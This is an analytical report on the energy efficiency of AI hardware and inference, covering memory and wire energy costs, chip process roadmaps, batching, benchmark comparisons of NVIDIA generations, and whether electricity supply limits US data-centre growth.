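Even at the efficiency ceiling, energy would allow far larger training runs than today's. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of the world's primary energy use, about 5 × 10²⁰ joules, would support roughly 10³⁵ 16-bit operations. That is about ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

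### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Sending a bit down a wire takes ½CV² joules, where V is the voltage and C is the wire's capacitance, which grows in proportion to its length, according to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026). On-chip wires have had a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, because making them thinner and packing them closer together has little effect on it. At 0.7 volts, sending a bit one centimetre takes about 0.5 picojoules. Moving a 16-bit number that far takes 8 picojoules, about 18 times as much as a 16-bit operation on the B200.

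The energy needed to send a bit along a given length of wire has not fallen as transistors have shrunk. According to *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), the wires in a modern chip routinely use more energy than its logic gates.

Moving data off the processor usually takes even more energy. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, measured memory power on three NVIDIA H200s, which use HBM3E stacked memory. The memory averaged 248 watts, 35% of the chip's rated power, while delivering 4.52 terabytes per second, or 6.9 picojoules per bit. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a new inference chip, cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for the same kind of memory. The measured figure probably includes more, such as standby power.

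For shorter and longer links, the published figures come from several places:

- *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) lists the energy of 64-bit reads from a small on-chip memory and from ordinary DDR memory.
- The UCIe standard for joining chips inside one package has targets of 0.25 and 0.5 picojoules per bit, as *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) notes. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) cites a 3-nanometre link that achieved 0.29.
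- *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (2026) covers copper cables.
- *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) estimates the energy of optical links.

| Path | Energy per bit |
|---|---|
| Small memory on the chip | 0.12 pJ |
| Between chips in one package | 0.25–0.5 pJ |
| Across a whole chip | 0.6 pJ |
| Copper cable of about one metre | 5 pJ |
| Stacked memory (HBM3E) | 3.4–6.9 pJ |
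| Pluggable optical module | 13 pJ |
| Ordinary DDR memory | 20 pJ |

Reading one 16-bit number from stacked memory at 6.9 picojoules per bit takes 110 picojoules, about as much energy as 250 operations on the B200. Chips can keep memory reads from dominating their energy use only by using each number hundreds of times per read.

Memory also limits how much a chip can gain from more efficient arithmetic. A GB200 reading its memory at the full 8 terabytes per second would use about 440 of its 1,200 watts to do so. Even if everything else on the chip used no energy, efficiency would rise only 2.7-fold. Most of the hundredfold gain is therefore out of reach unless chips read memory far less often or use much less energy per read.

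The next generation of memory, HBM4, doesn't solve this. Olgun and colleagues estimate that at full speed it will use almost the same energy per bit as HBM3E, or up to 6% less at lower voltages. Rubin's memory would draw about 1,000 watts at full speed at the modelled 6.7 picojoules per bit, and about 530 watts at RPU's lower figure. Olgun and colleagues extrapolated from measurements of older HBM2 chips, and note that better manufacturing could reduce energy use.

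Some published comparisons exaggerate what shorter paths can save. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) reports that the CS-3, a Cerebras processor that fills an entire silicon wafer, moves data 161 millimetres with 34,454 times less energy per byte than an H100 system. Charging 161 millimetres of ordinary on-chip wire takes about 8 picojoules per bit, roughly what an external link uses, so the gap cannot come from the wires. The paper's formula also divides power by time instead of multiplying them to get energy. In the same test, the CS-3's advantage over Groq's chips was a more believable 2.74 times.

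### Gains on production roadmaps

Finer manufacturing is the most predictable source of further energy savings. The chip maker TSMC put its first 2-nanometre process, N2, into volume production in late 2025. It has published the energy savings at constant speed for most of the processes that follow.

| Process | Compared with | Power saving | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2P | N3E (3 nm) | 36% | 2026 |
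| A16 (1.6 nm) | N2P | 15–20% | 2026–2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 8–10% | 2028 |
| A14 (1.4 nm) | N2 | up to 30% | 2028 |
| A12 (1.2 nm) | A16 | not published | 2029 |

The savings for N2P, A16 and A14 come from TSMC's technology page, and those for N2U come from a TSMC announcement (2026). A16 moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, which frees space for signals on the front and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) quotes TSMC executive Kevin Zhang as expecting volume production of A16 in 2027, but 황 (2026), in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*, cites a Taiwanese report that production would start in the last quarter of 2026.

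NVIDIA plans to release Feynman, the architecture after Rubin, in 2028, reportedly on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process, according to TrendForce (2026). If Rubin's 3-nanometre process is about as efficient as N3E, the move would cut the power of the logic circuits to

0.64 × (0.80 to 0.85) = 0.51 to 0.54

of its present level, which raises their efficiency by 84–95%. Over two years, that would match the old trend of about 40% a year. But memory and links won't improve by the same amount. If they take 40% of the chip's power and stay the same, the gain for the whole chip is about 39%, or 18% a year. It would be smaller again if NVIDIA used part of the saving to raise clock speeds, as it did with Rubin.

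The following step, from A16 to A12, looks slower. TSMC hasn't given figures for A12, but Tom's Hardware expects gains similar to those of A14 over N2. A 30% power saving would improve logic efficiency by 43%, or about 20% a year if the step takes two years.

heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026) reports from Jensen Huang's keynote that Feynman will also stack GPU dies on top of each other, whereas current designs place them side by side. Stacking replaces millimetres of wire with far shorter vertical connections. NVIDIA has not published how much energy this saves. The direct saving may be modest, because Blackwell's two dies exchange 10 terabytes per second, which takes only 20 to 40 watts at UCIe's energy targets. To save more, designers would have to rearrange the circuits so that signals within each die also travel less far. Stacked dies are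 also harder to cool, because they produce the heat of two chips in the area of one.

Optical links are arriving at about the same time. TSMC planned to begin production in 2026 of co-packaged optics, which place the optical components beside the processor, and says they are twice as power-efficient as pluggable modules. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* estimates a smaller gain for the first versions, from 13 picojoules per bit to 12, because the chip still spends energy driving fast electrical signals to the optical parts. A photonic interposer, a base layer that carries light underneath the processor, would need 4.3 picojoules per bit. At these rates, a GPU sending 32 terabits per second would use 416 watts with pluggable modules, 384 with co-packaged optics and 138 with a photonic interposer.

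A one-metre copper cable already uses about 5 picojoules per bit, so optical links will save little energy inside a rack. Their main advantage is that they work over longer distances. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) reports that optical links will let NVIDIA connect up to 1,152 Feynman GPUs as one system, and that copper versions will remain on sale.

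### Gains still in the laboratory

Lowering the voltage has the largest theoretical potential to save energy, because switching energy falls with the square of the voltage. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite reaches only 0.6 volts, which would save about a quarter of the switching energy used at 0.7 volts. Lowering it to 0.2 volts would cut switching energy 12-fold, and studies of small circuits have found that total energy use is lowest near that voltage. Below it, transistors leak so much that total energy use rises again.

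In theory, a transistor can switch at as little as 36 millivolts, but it would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, too small a difference for complex circuits to work reliably. Ho and colleagues also cite an estimate of 500 millivolts for the practical minimum. Another obstacle to lowering the voltage is that transistors switch more slowly, as they did in NVIDIA's experimental 5-nanometre chip.

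Several groups are trying to reduce the energy needed to read memory. The RPU design would shorten the paths inside stacked memory by giving each module much less capacity. Its designers estimate that it would use 1.45 picojoules per bit, 2.4 times less than HBM3E, but the price per gigabyte would be 1.81 times as high. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) recommends processing data near the memory and stacking memory on logic. Ma and Patterson both work at Google, but they present these as research directions, not planned products.

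The largest claimed efficiency gains come from computing with light. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) reports simulations in which photonic processors used at least 229 times less energy than electronic ones. The simulations assumed moderate to aggressive improvements in photonic components, so they are weak evidence about chips that anyone could build soon.

Analog chips avoid much of the data movement by computing inside the memory. Each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. When the chip applies a voltage to the cell, the resulting current equals the voltage times the conductance, and joining the wires from many cells adds their currents. Neuromorphic chips use other ideas from the brain, such as sending signals only when something changes.

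Katti and colleagues list Intel's Loihi 2, a digital neuromorphic chip, at about 15 trillion operations per joule, IBM's analog HERMES at up to 9.8 trillion and the H100 at 5.65 trillion. The H100 figure is for sparse 8-bit arithmetic, and its dense figure is half that. But Rubin already reaches 7.6 to 9.7 trillion in dense 8-bit arithmetic, about the same as HERMES. These comparisons are rough because the chips don't all perform the same kind of operation. Loihi 2 is also so small that it would take more than 500 of them to match one Rubin's 8-bit speed.

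Katti and colleagues expect analog and neuromorphic designs to improve efficiency by 10 to 100 times over the next 10 to 20 years, compared with chips made on a 28-nanometre process. According to Dally, moving from 28 to 4 nanometres improved efficiency by 2.5 to 3 times, so the remaining advantage over a 4-nanometre chip like the H100 would be roughly 3 to 40 times. Analog memory cells vary from one to the next and drift over time, and neuromorphic networks are hard to train. Katti and colleagues think data centres are unlikely to use these chips alongside GPUs in the near term, and that robots and small sensors are a better fit.

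## 2023 to 2026: Energy per unit of AI output

AI systems can produce more output per joule even when their chips don't do more operations per joule. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reports that the typical text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant took 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. The paper attributes nearly all of the gain to better models and busier machines. Gains from busier machines end once the chips are fully busy, but new models keep doing the same job with less computation.

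### The gap between arithmetic and output

Researchers usually measure a language model's efficiency in joules per token. Data-centre operators prefer tokens per megawatt, the number of tokens a system generates per second for each megawatt it draws. One is the reciprocal of the other. A megawatt is a million joules per second, so a system that generates 100,000 tokens per second per megawatt uses 10 joules per token. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns against comparing figures based on a site's total power supply with figures based on measured chip power, because only the site figures include the building's overhead.

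*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy that H100 and B200 chips used to run 46 models in 1,858 configurations. One was Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, running on a single B200. Each token takes at least one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 64 billion operations, which would use 0.028 joules at the B200's rated 2.25 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. The measured energy per token was 0.151 joules for ordinary chat, about 5 times as much, and 0.312 joules for long chains of reasoning, about 11 times as much.

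Part of the gap comes from processing the user's prompt, because the measurement spreads that energy over the generated tokens. Much of the rest comes from moving data and from static power, which a chip draws whether or not it is calculating. Energy per token can therefore fall a lot without more efficient arithmetic.

### Batching and memory

To generate one token for one user, the chip has to read from memory all the weights it needs. Qwen 3 32B is 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a B200 reading 8 terabytes per second needs 8 milliseconds to read them. The arithmetic takes 0.03 milliseconds, and the circuits that do it are idle the rest of the time. At the 6.9 picojoules per bit that Olgun and colleagues measured, reading the weights also uses about 3.5 joules, more than 100 times the energy of the arithmetic.

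Operators avoid most of this waste by batching. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce a token for each of many users. With 128 users, the energy for reading falls to 0.028 joules per token, the same as for the arithmetic. With about 280 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, so a larger batch no longer fills idle circuits. Faster memory shortens the read, so the chip needs fewer users to stay busy and can answer each one sooner.

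Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five, though each user waited longer for each token. The gain levels off once the chip is busy. A Qwen 3 coding model was close to that point at a batch size of 512, while DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, still used less energy per token with each increase in batch size, up to the largest batch that fit in the memory of eight B200s.

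Memory capacity limits the batch size because the chip also has to store intermediate results for every conversation, and these grow as the conversation gets longer. Running Qwen 3 32B, the B200 could handle 512 ordinary chats at once, but only 128 conversations with long reasoning. The smaller batch and longer conversations doubled the energy per token. Reasoning answers also had 11 times as many tokens, so each took 2,192 joules, compared with 95 for a chat answer.

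Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic saved much less energy than the 50% that chip ratings imply. The 8-bit versions of models typically used 11% less energy than the 16-bit versions in batches of 65 to 256, but 30% more in batches of 8 to 16. Converting between formats adds steps that don't run on the fast matrix circuits, and small batches leave the faster 8-bit circuits idle even more of the time. Better software could narrow the gap between rated and measured savings, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about Rubin's 8-bit ratings.

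The measured gain from newer chips was closer to the ratings. At matched response times, the B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons running language models, with a median saving of 35%, compared with the 37% implied by the chips' rated 16-bit efficiencies. Results ranged widely, from 82% less energy to 53% more, mostly because some models fit one chip's memory better than the other's.

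### Linked chips, experts and guessed tokens

Linking chips pools their memory, which can allow larger batches. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B nearly fills an H100's memory, which leaves room for a batch of only 64. Two linked H100s could run a batch of 2,048 and used 68% less energy per token at their best setting. A B200 has enough memory to run a batch of 3,072 by itself, so adding a second one only increased the energy spent on communication.

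Mixture-of-experts models divide much of their network into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Qwen 3 30B A3B has 30 billion weights but uses about 3 billion per token. Chung and colleagues found that the conventional 32-billion-weight model used 3.56 times as much energy per token. Qwen 3 30B A3B does about a tenth of the arithmetic, but its energy use fell much less than that, partly because the unused experts still occupy memory.

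These models are also harder to batch, because the tokens in a batch scatter among many experts, leaving only a few for each. According to NVIDIA, spreading the experts across the 72 chips of a rack raises the effective batch size, since each chip holds fewer experts and receives more tokens for each one. The chips then have to exchange data at every step, which is practical only with very fast links.

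Speculative decoding can get several tokens from one read of the weights. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass and keeps the ones it accepts. Rejected guesses waste arithmetic, so the method helps most when batches are small and the arithmetic circuits would otherwise be idle. The Decoder describes a variant called multi-token prediction, in which one pass generates several tokens. It also describes processing prompts separately from generating new tokens. Processing a prompt is mostly arithmetic and generating tokens is mostly memory access, so operators can tune separate groups of chips for each.

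### Software gains on unchanged hardware

*Energy Improvements Over Time* (2026) examines the effect of a year of software optimisation, with the model and chip held constant. It comes from the University of Michigan's ML.ENERGY project, which also produced the measurements by Chung and colleagues.

Results from MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks, suggest how large such gains can be. NVIDIA published per-chip results for DeepSeek R1 in September 2025. According to NVIDIA, the cloud company Nebius had raised the GB300's output under response-time limits 2.7-fold by April 2026. The table combines these figures with a four-rack result reported by The Decoder and with the chips' rated power. MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, did not verify the H200 result.

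| System | Rated power per chip | Tokens per second per chip, no time limit | Tokens per second per chip, with time limits | Tokens per rated joule, no time limit | Tokens per rated joule, with time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 700 W | 1,253 | 556 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| GB200 | 1,200 W | 4,024 | 2,327 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| GB300, September 2025 | 1,400 W | 5,842 | 2,907 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| GB300, April 2026 | 1,400 W | 8,650 | 7,850 | 6.2 | 5.6 |

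With time limits, six months of software work raised the GB300's output per joule far more than the step from GB200 to GB300 did. The actual gain was probably a little smaller, because a busier chip draws more power.

Much of this gain can't be repeated on the same test. Time limits reduced the GB300's output by half in September 2025 but by only about a tenth in April 2026, and output with limits can't exceed output without them. Further gains have to come from raising output both with and without limits. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page reports up to 1.6 times more performance from software in the September 2026 round, so tuning was still producing gains.

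### Rubin against Blackwell

In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave published the first Rubin results in tokens per megawatt, from an engineering sample of a Vera Rubin rack running DeepSeek R1. The test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, with 4-bit arithmetic and speculative decoding. Ibarra and colleagues compared the results with their own Blackwell benchmarks, which they recalculated to count power in the same way, but they had not verified CoreWeave's figures.

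| Speed for each user | Rubin's output per megawatt relative to GB300, July 2026 software | Relative to GB200, 2025 software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per second | about 2× | under 3× at the lowest speeds |
| 150 tokens per second | between 2× and 4× | about 10× |
| 200 tokens per second | about 4× | about 6× |
| 300 tokens per second | 5.4× | GB200 can't reach this speed |

CoreWeave's headline tenfold gain at 150 tokens per second holds only against year-old software. The 5.4-fold gain at 300 tokens per second is also misleading, because the GB300 can barely run that fast. At that speed, Rubin generated about 96,000 tokens per second per megawatt, or roughly 10 joules per token.

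A simple model shows why the ratio depends so strongly on speed. Suppose each step takes a fixed time F, for reading weights and exchanging data between chips, plus a time c for each user in the batch. If every user must receive a token every T milliseconds, the number of users a system can serve is

(T − F) ÷ c

Suppose an old system has F = 4 milliseconds and c = 0.02, and a new one is twice as fast in both respects on the same power.

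| Speed for each user | T | Users, old system | Users, new system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens per second | 20 ms | 800 | 1,800 | 2.25× |
| 200 tokens per second | 5 ms | 50 | 300 | 6× |
| 240 tokens per second | 4.17 ms | 8 | 217 | 26× |

The new system is never more than twice as fast, but the ratio grows without limit as T approaches the old system's fixed time. A vendor can therefore get almost any multiple by choosing the speed at which it compares the two systems.

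This helps explain NVIDIA's August 2026 claim that Rubin delivers up to 30 times more throughput per megawatt than the GB300 (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). NVIDIA measured the gain with AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded coding-agent sessions, on DeepSeek V4-Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. Agent sessions accumulate long histories, which fill memory and shrink batches, so they probably favour Rubin's faster memory more than CoreWeave's short test did.

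The GB300's efficiency advantage over the H200 depends heavily on the model. In NVIDIA's results on the same benchmark, the GB300 delivered up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and up to 80 times with Kimi K3. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,575 gigabytes in NVIDIA's 4-bit format, but a server with eight H200s has only about 1,130 gigabytes of GPU memory. The model therefore has to be split between H200 servers, and the links between them are much slower than those inside a GB300 rack.

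Later MLPerf rounds, which follow common rules, gave smaller multiples. In September, Rubin's throughput was up to 3.7 times the GB300's. After adjusting for the chips' rated power, the gain was 2.3 to 2.9 times per watt, depending on Rubin's power setting. In November, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported more than ten times the previous generation's throughput per watt on agentic work, in the first round of a new benchmark. That result, which NVIDIA submitted itself, is a third of the August claim, though the tests differ.

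Training efficiency has improved much less. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Rubin trained models up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra in the November round. If the systems had equal numbers of chips, that is 1.2 to 1.6 times the performance per rated watt. Response times don't matter in training, so developers can use large batches on either chip.

Together, these results suggest that Rubin roughly doubles output per joule when slow responses are acceptable and multiplies it several times when responses must be fast. Both gains are larger than its flat 16-bit efficiency would predict.

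### Energy per prompt

Google's measurement is unusual because it covers a service in use, including the energy used by idle machines and cooling. The median Gemini text prompt took 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, about as much as a 100-watt television uses in nine seconds. Elsworth and colleagues estimate that model improvements cut energy per prompt 23-fold over the year and better utilisation cut it a further 1.4-fold, a combined reduction of about 32-fold. The model improvements included mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one.

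Google's median energy per prompt depends on which models people use. Elsworth and colleagues rank the company's models by average energy per prompt, find the one that serves the middle prompt, and report that model's average. If Google moved most users from a large model to a small one, the median would drop at once, even if neither model had changed. This would save energy, but Google could repeat the saving only by moving users to a still smaller model. The median also doesn't show how much energy the heaviest prompts use, though they account for a disproportionate share of the total.

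Long answers can outweigh efficiency gains. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues estimate that improvements in models, serving software and hardware could together cut energy per query 8- to 20-fold. Their standard query, with a median of 300 output tokens, uses 0.31 watt-hours, according to Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference*. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses 3.91 watt-hours, about 13 times as much. A user who switches to long reasoning would therefore use up most of the projected saving.

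### Smaller models that match older ones

Using a smaller model to save energy makes sense only if its answers are still good enough. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured accuracy divided by average power. The study ran about a million questions, half of them real ChatGPT prompts, through the best model and chip available for local use in each of three years. Each chip answered one question at a time. An answer to a chat prompt counted as correct if another model judged it at least as good as a much larger model's answer.

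| Year | Model | Chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Implied average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS 120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold, which the researchers split into a factor of 3.1 from models and 1.7 from chips. Dividing accuracy by accuracy per watt gives the power in the last column, and the chip factor is the drop in that power from 293 watts to 171. Accuracy per watt doesn't account for how long an answer takes, so a slow chip that draws little power scores well even if it uses more energy per answer. Accuracy per joule, which does account for time, rose 18-fold. Chips contributed a factor of 5.9 to that rise because the newer ones also finished sooner.

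The contribution from models is more relevant to data centres, but on these questions it can add at most another 1.4-fold gain, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Harder questions would leave more room, though progress on the hardest reasoning problems was much slower.

The results for local chips also don't transfer directly to data centres, where batching changes the energy per answer. On cloud chips, batches of 64 queries gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule as single queries. Sending easy questions to small models may be more useful to operators. In a simulation of 80 million queries, a router that chose correctly 80% of the time used 64% less energy than sending every query to a large model.

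### Between the chip and the grid

Epoch AI's estimate that GPUs receive about 40% of an AI data centre's power uses a peak PUE of 1.4, the average of 1.44 for large data centres in general and 1.35 for AI sites. Google reports an average of 1.09 across its data centres, and using that instead gives

1.53 × 1.14 × 1.09 = 1.90

which puts the GPUs' average share at 53%. This agrees with the 50–60% for very large data centres that Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, reports from the International Energy Agency.

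Google's measurements divide the energy of its median prompt as follows.

| Component | Watt-hours per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and electrical losses | 0.02 | 8% |

Eliminating all the energy used outside the AI chips would make each prompt only 1.7 times as energy-efficient. The ordinary processors and their memory account for three times as much energy as cooling and electrical losses, so designers have more to gain from improving the processors and memory.

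NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives a PUE of about 1.25 for Blackwell and 1.1 for Rubin, which uses only liquid cooling. Rubin can be cooled with water at 45 °C, a temperature that outside air can maintain in many climates with little help from chillers. Lowering PUE from 1.25 to 1.1 leaves 14% more power for computing, and lowering it further to 1.0 would add only another 10%. Ibarra and colleagues assumed the same PUE for both chips because most data centres must accommodate many kinds of equipment.

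Operators can also fit more chips into the same supply by running them below full power. NVIDIA says this allows up to 30% more GPUs in a 500-megawatt site. The gain comes from using capacity that operators had set aside for peaks, so it too is available only once.

### Gains that can recur

Better cooling, less idle time and larger batches can each save only a limited amount of energy, and the largest operators are already near some of those limits. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that earlier growth in computing benefited from moving work out of inefficient company server rooms into cloud data centres. The leading AI developers started in efficient data centres, so they can't gain from the same move.

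Each new chip design brings a new round of software gains, but the gains don't fully accumulate from one design to the next. Blackwell couldn't run the low-level routines written for the H100's generation, so engineers had to write new ones. Rubin can run Blackwell's routines but needs more tuning to reach full speed, and Feynman will need new routines. Each design therefore improves for a year or more after its release, while its successor starts with untuned software. If a new chip's advantage is measured against the old chip running its earlier software, multiplying that advantage by the old chip's software gains would count the same improvement twice.

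Memory bandwidth can improve with every generation, but the energy needed to move each bit is falling slowly, so faster memory saves energy mostly by keeping the rest of the chip busy. Once the chip is fully busy, more bandwidth brings no further saving of this kind.

Model improvements are the most promising source of repeated efficiency gains. Nobody has established the minimum computation a given task requires, and developers have reduced computation in several independent ways, including better training data, distillation and mixtures of experts. But they also use part of each gain for larger models and longer reasoning, and cheaper output tends to raise demand.

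## 2025 and 2026: Is electricity already the limit on AI growth?

Electricity already affects where and how fast American companies can build AI data centres, but it does not seem to have capped how much they build. Since 2025, some American operators have been unable to get enough electricity to run all the chips they could get. They can probably solve this within a year or two by paying more for it, because electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of running an AI chip. In China, operators are short of chips rather than electricity.

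### How much power AI data centres have

The chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run. For late 2026, a rough total can be worked out from Epoch AI's database of AI data centres, which it compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements. The 99 sites in it have 20.4 gigawatts of facility power, of which 15.7 gigawatts is for the computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026. If the missing sites need as much power for their computing as the listed ones, the worldwide total is

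20.4 ÷ 0.46 = 44 gigawatts

The database could cover anywhere from 30% to 79% of total capacity, which would put the total between 26 and 68 gigawatts. Sites draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, so the 99 in the database probably consume 12 to 16 gigawatts.

The table lists the five largest sites. An H100 equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip.

| Site | Power for computing | H100 equivalents | Watts per H100 equivalent |
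|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 845 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,268 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 809 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 878 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 827 |

New Carlisle needs about 50% more power per unit of computing than the others, probably because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips instead of NVIDIA's. It was the largest site in early November, when Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Some of Colossus 2's 300-megawatt increase since then may come from a revised estimate instead of new construction, since about one in five of Epoch AI's power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

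### The case that power is the limit

A data centre needs a building, a source of electricity and equipment to connect them, and the building is usually the quickest to finish. The times below for grid work and data-centre construction come from Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), and those for turbines come from Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025).

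| Step in the United States | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Building a gigawatt-scale data centre | up to 2 years |
| Small gas turbine, from order to operation | 1.5–2 years |
| Transformers and circuit breakers, from order to delivery | about 3 years |
| Large gas turbine plant, from order to operation | 3–4 years |
| Connecting a new power plant to the grid | 4–6 years |
| Completing a new transmission line | more than 10 years |

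A company that ordered its chips, building and power plant on the same day could therefore have a finished building full of chips years before the new plant was on the grid. American electricity demand grew by less than 1% a year for two decades, so equipment makers and utilities had little reason to keep spare capacity.

*AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, a translated Weijin Research article published by Ma, collects executives' remarks on the problem from autumn 2025. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was short of power more than of GPUs, and that chips sit idle without a powered building to put them in. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would build much larger clusters if it could get the energy. The head of the utility NextEra said a customer needing 1 gigawatt was manageable but one needing 5 would take a lot of work. The highest-capacity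 American transmission corridors can carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances.

Uncertainty about future demand makes the delays worse. Utilities hesitate to build for AI companies whose demand might disappear. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that large buyers also hesitate to sign long contracts, because they would be locked in if much cheaper energy became available.

Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. It expected a single training run to need a 2-gigawatt data centre in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. With a handful of companies competing, training would need 20–25 gigawatts, and Anthropic expected inference to need about as much again. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. If the same share applies to power, the country had about 22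 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025 and has about 32 now. The 50-gigawatt total now looks reachable, since adding another 10 gigawatts a year would bring the country to roughly that level by the end of 2028.

The estimate for single sites looks too high. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest project that Epoch AI tracks, should have 2,263 megawatts for computing when it is finished in 2028, or about 2.7 gigawatts with cooling. That is roughly half of what Anthropic expected one training run to need that year. Power may be harder to get at one site than spread across many. Developers may also want very large sites less than they did, because, according to Epoch AI, they now focus less on one large training run at one location.

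*The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the broadest argument for a power limit. It proposes that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the whole system's efficiency in tokens per joule. It also cites a warning by ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, that energy use could limit training. CSIS concludes that power is now the main constraint on AI progress.

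That conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. Computing would equal power times efficiency times utilisation even in a country with unlimited electricity and too few chips. To show that power is the limit, CSIS would need evidence that operators have chips they cannot power. Nadella's remark is evidence of that for one company at one time. Epoch AI also notes that companies have an incentive to complain about power because they want it to be cheaper.

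### The case against

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power would delay American data centres by months, not years. It thinks the country's flat electricity supply is weak evidence of how fast the United States could add power if customers were willing to pay, because demand was also flat and real prices barely moved for twenty years. To test this, Epoch AI assumed that AI would need 100 gigawatts by 2030, about 10% of the country's peak capacity, and looked for ways to supply it.

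| Source | Potential by 2030 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | over 200 GW of production worldwide | Most turbines go to other buyers |
| Solar panels | 200 GW installed, equivalent to about 40 GW of data-centre supply | Land, storage and permits |
| Flexible demand | 76 GW of spare grid capacity | Data centres must cut their use at peak times |

The gas figure is much larger than the supply AI data centers could use. GE Vernova's and Siemens's production targets add up to about 246 gigawatts from 2026 to 2030, assuming output stays level after 2028. The United States provides about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If turbine sales follow the same split, American buyers would get about 72 gigawatts. Grid planners count on about 80% of gas capacity at peak demand, so the dependable supply would be about 57 gigawatts. Part of that would serve factories and households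 or replace retiring power plants.

Epoch AI argues that AI companies can outbid other buyers for turbines and pay for more to be made. Turbine makers plan to spend several billion dollars on expansion, which is tiny compared with the trillions going into computing equipment. Companies are also buying smaller turbines derived from jet engines, which can cost over 50% more than large ones but arrive in about half the time. Elon Musk's xAI rented gas turbines, ran some of them before it had permits and imported a dismantled gas plant from abroad. Ostrovsky reports that xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. This speed led to a spike in nearby levels of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that aggravates respiratory disease.

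Solar power needs no turbines, and American factories can already make more panels than the country installs. But panels produce nothing at night. Epoch AI estimates that a 1-gigawatt data centre would need about 5 gigawatts of panels, covering 150 square kilometres, or two and a half Manhattans. One proposal is to build such sites off the grid in the Southwest in about two years each, with batteries and some gas as backup. Epoch AI knew of no plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre powered mainly by the sun, so solar is the most speculative of the power sources it considered.

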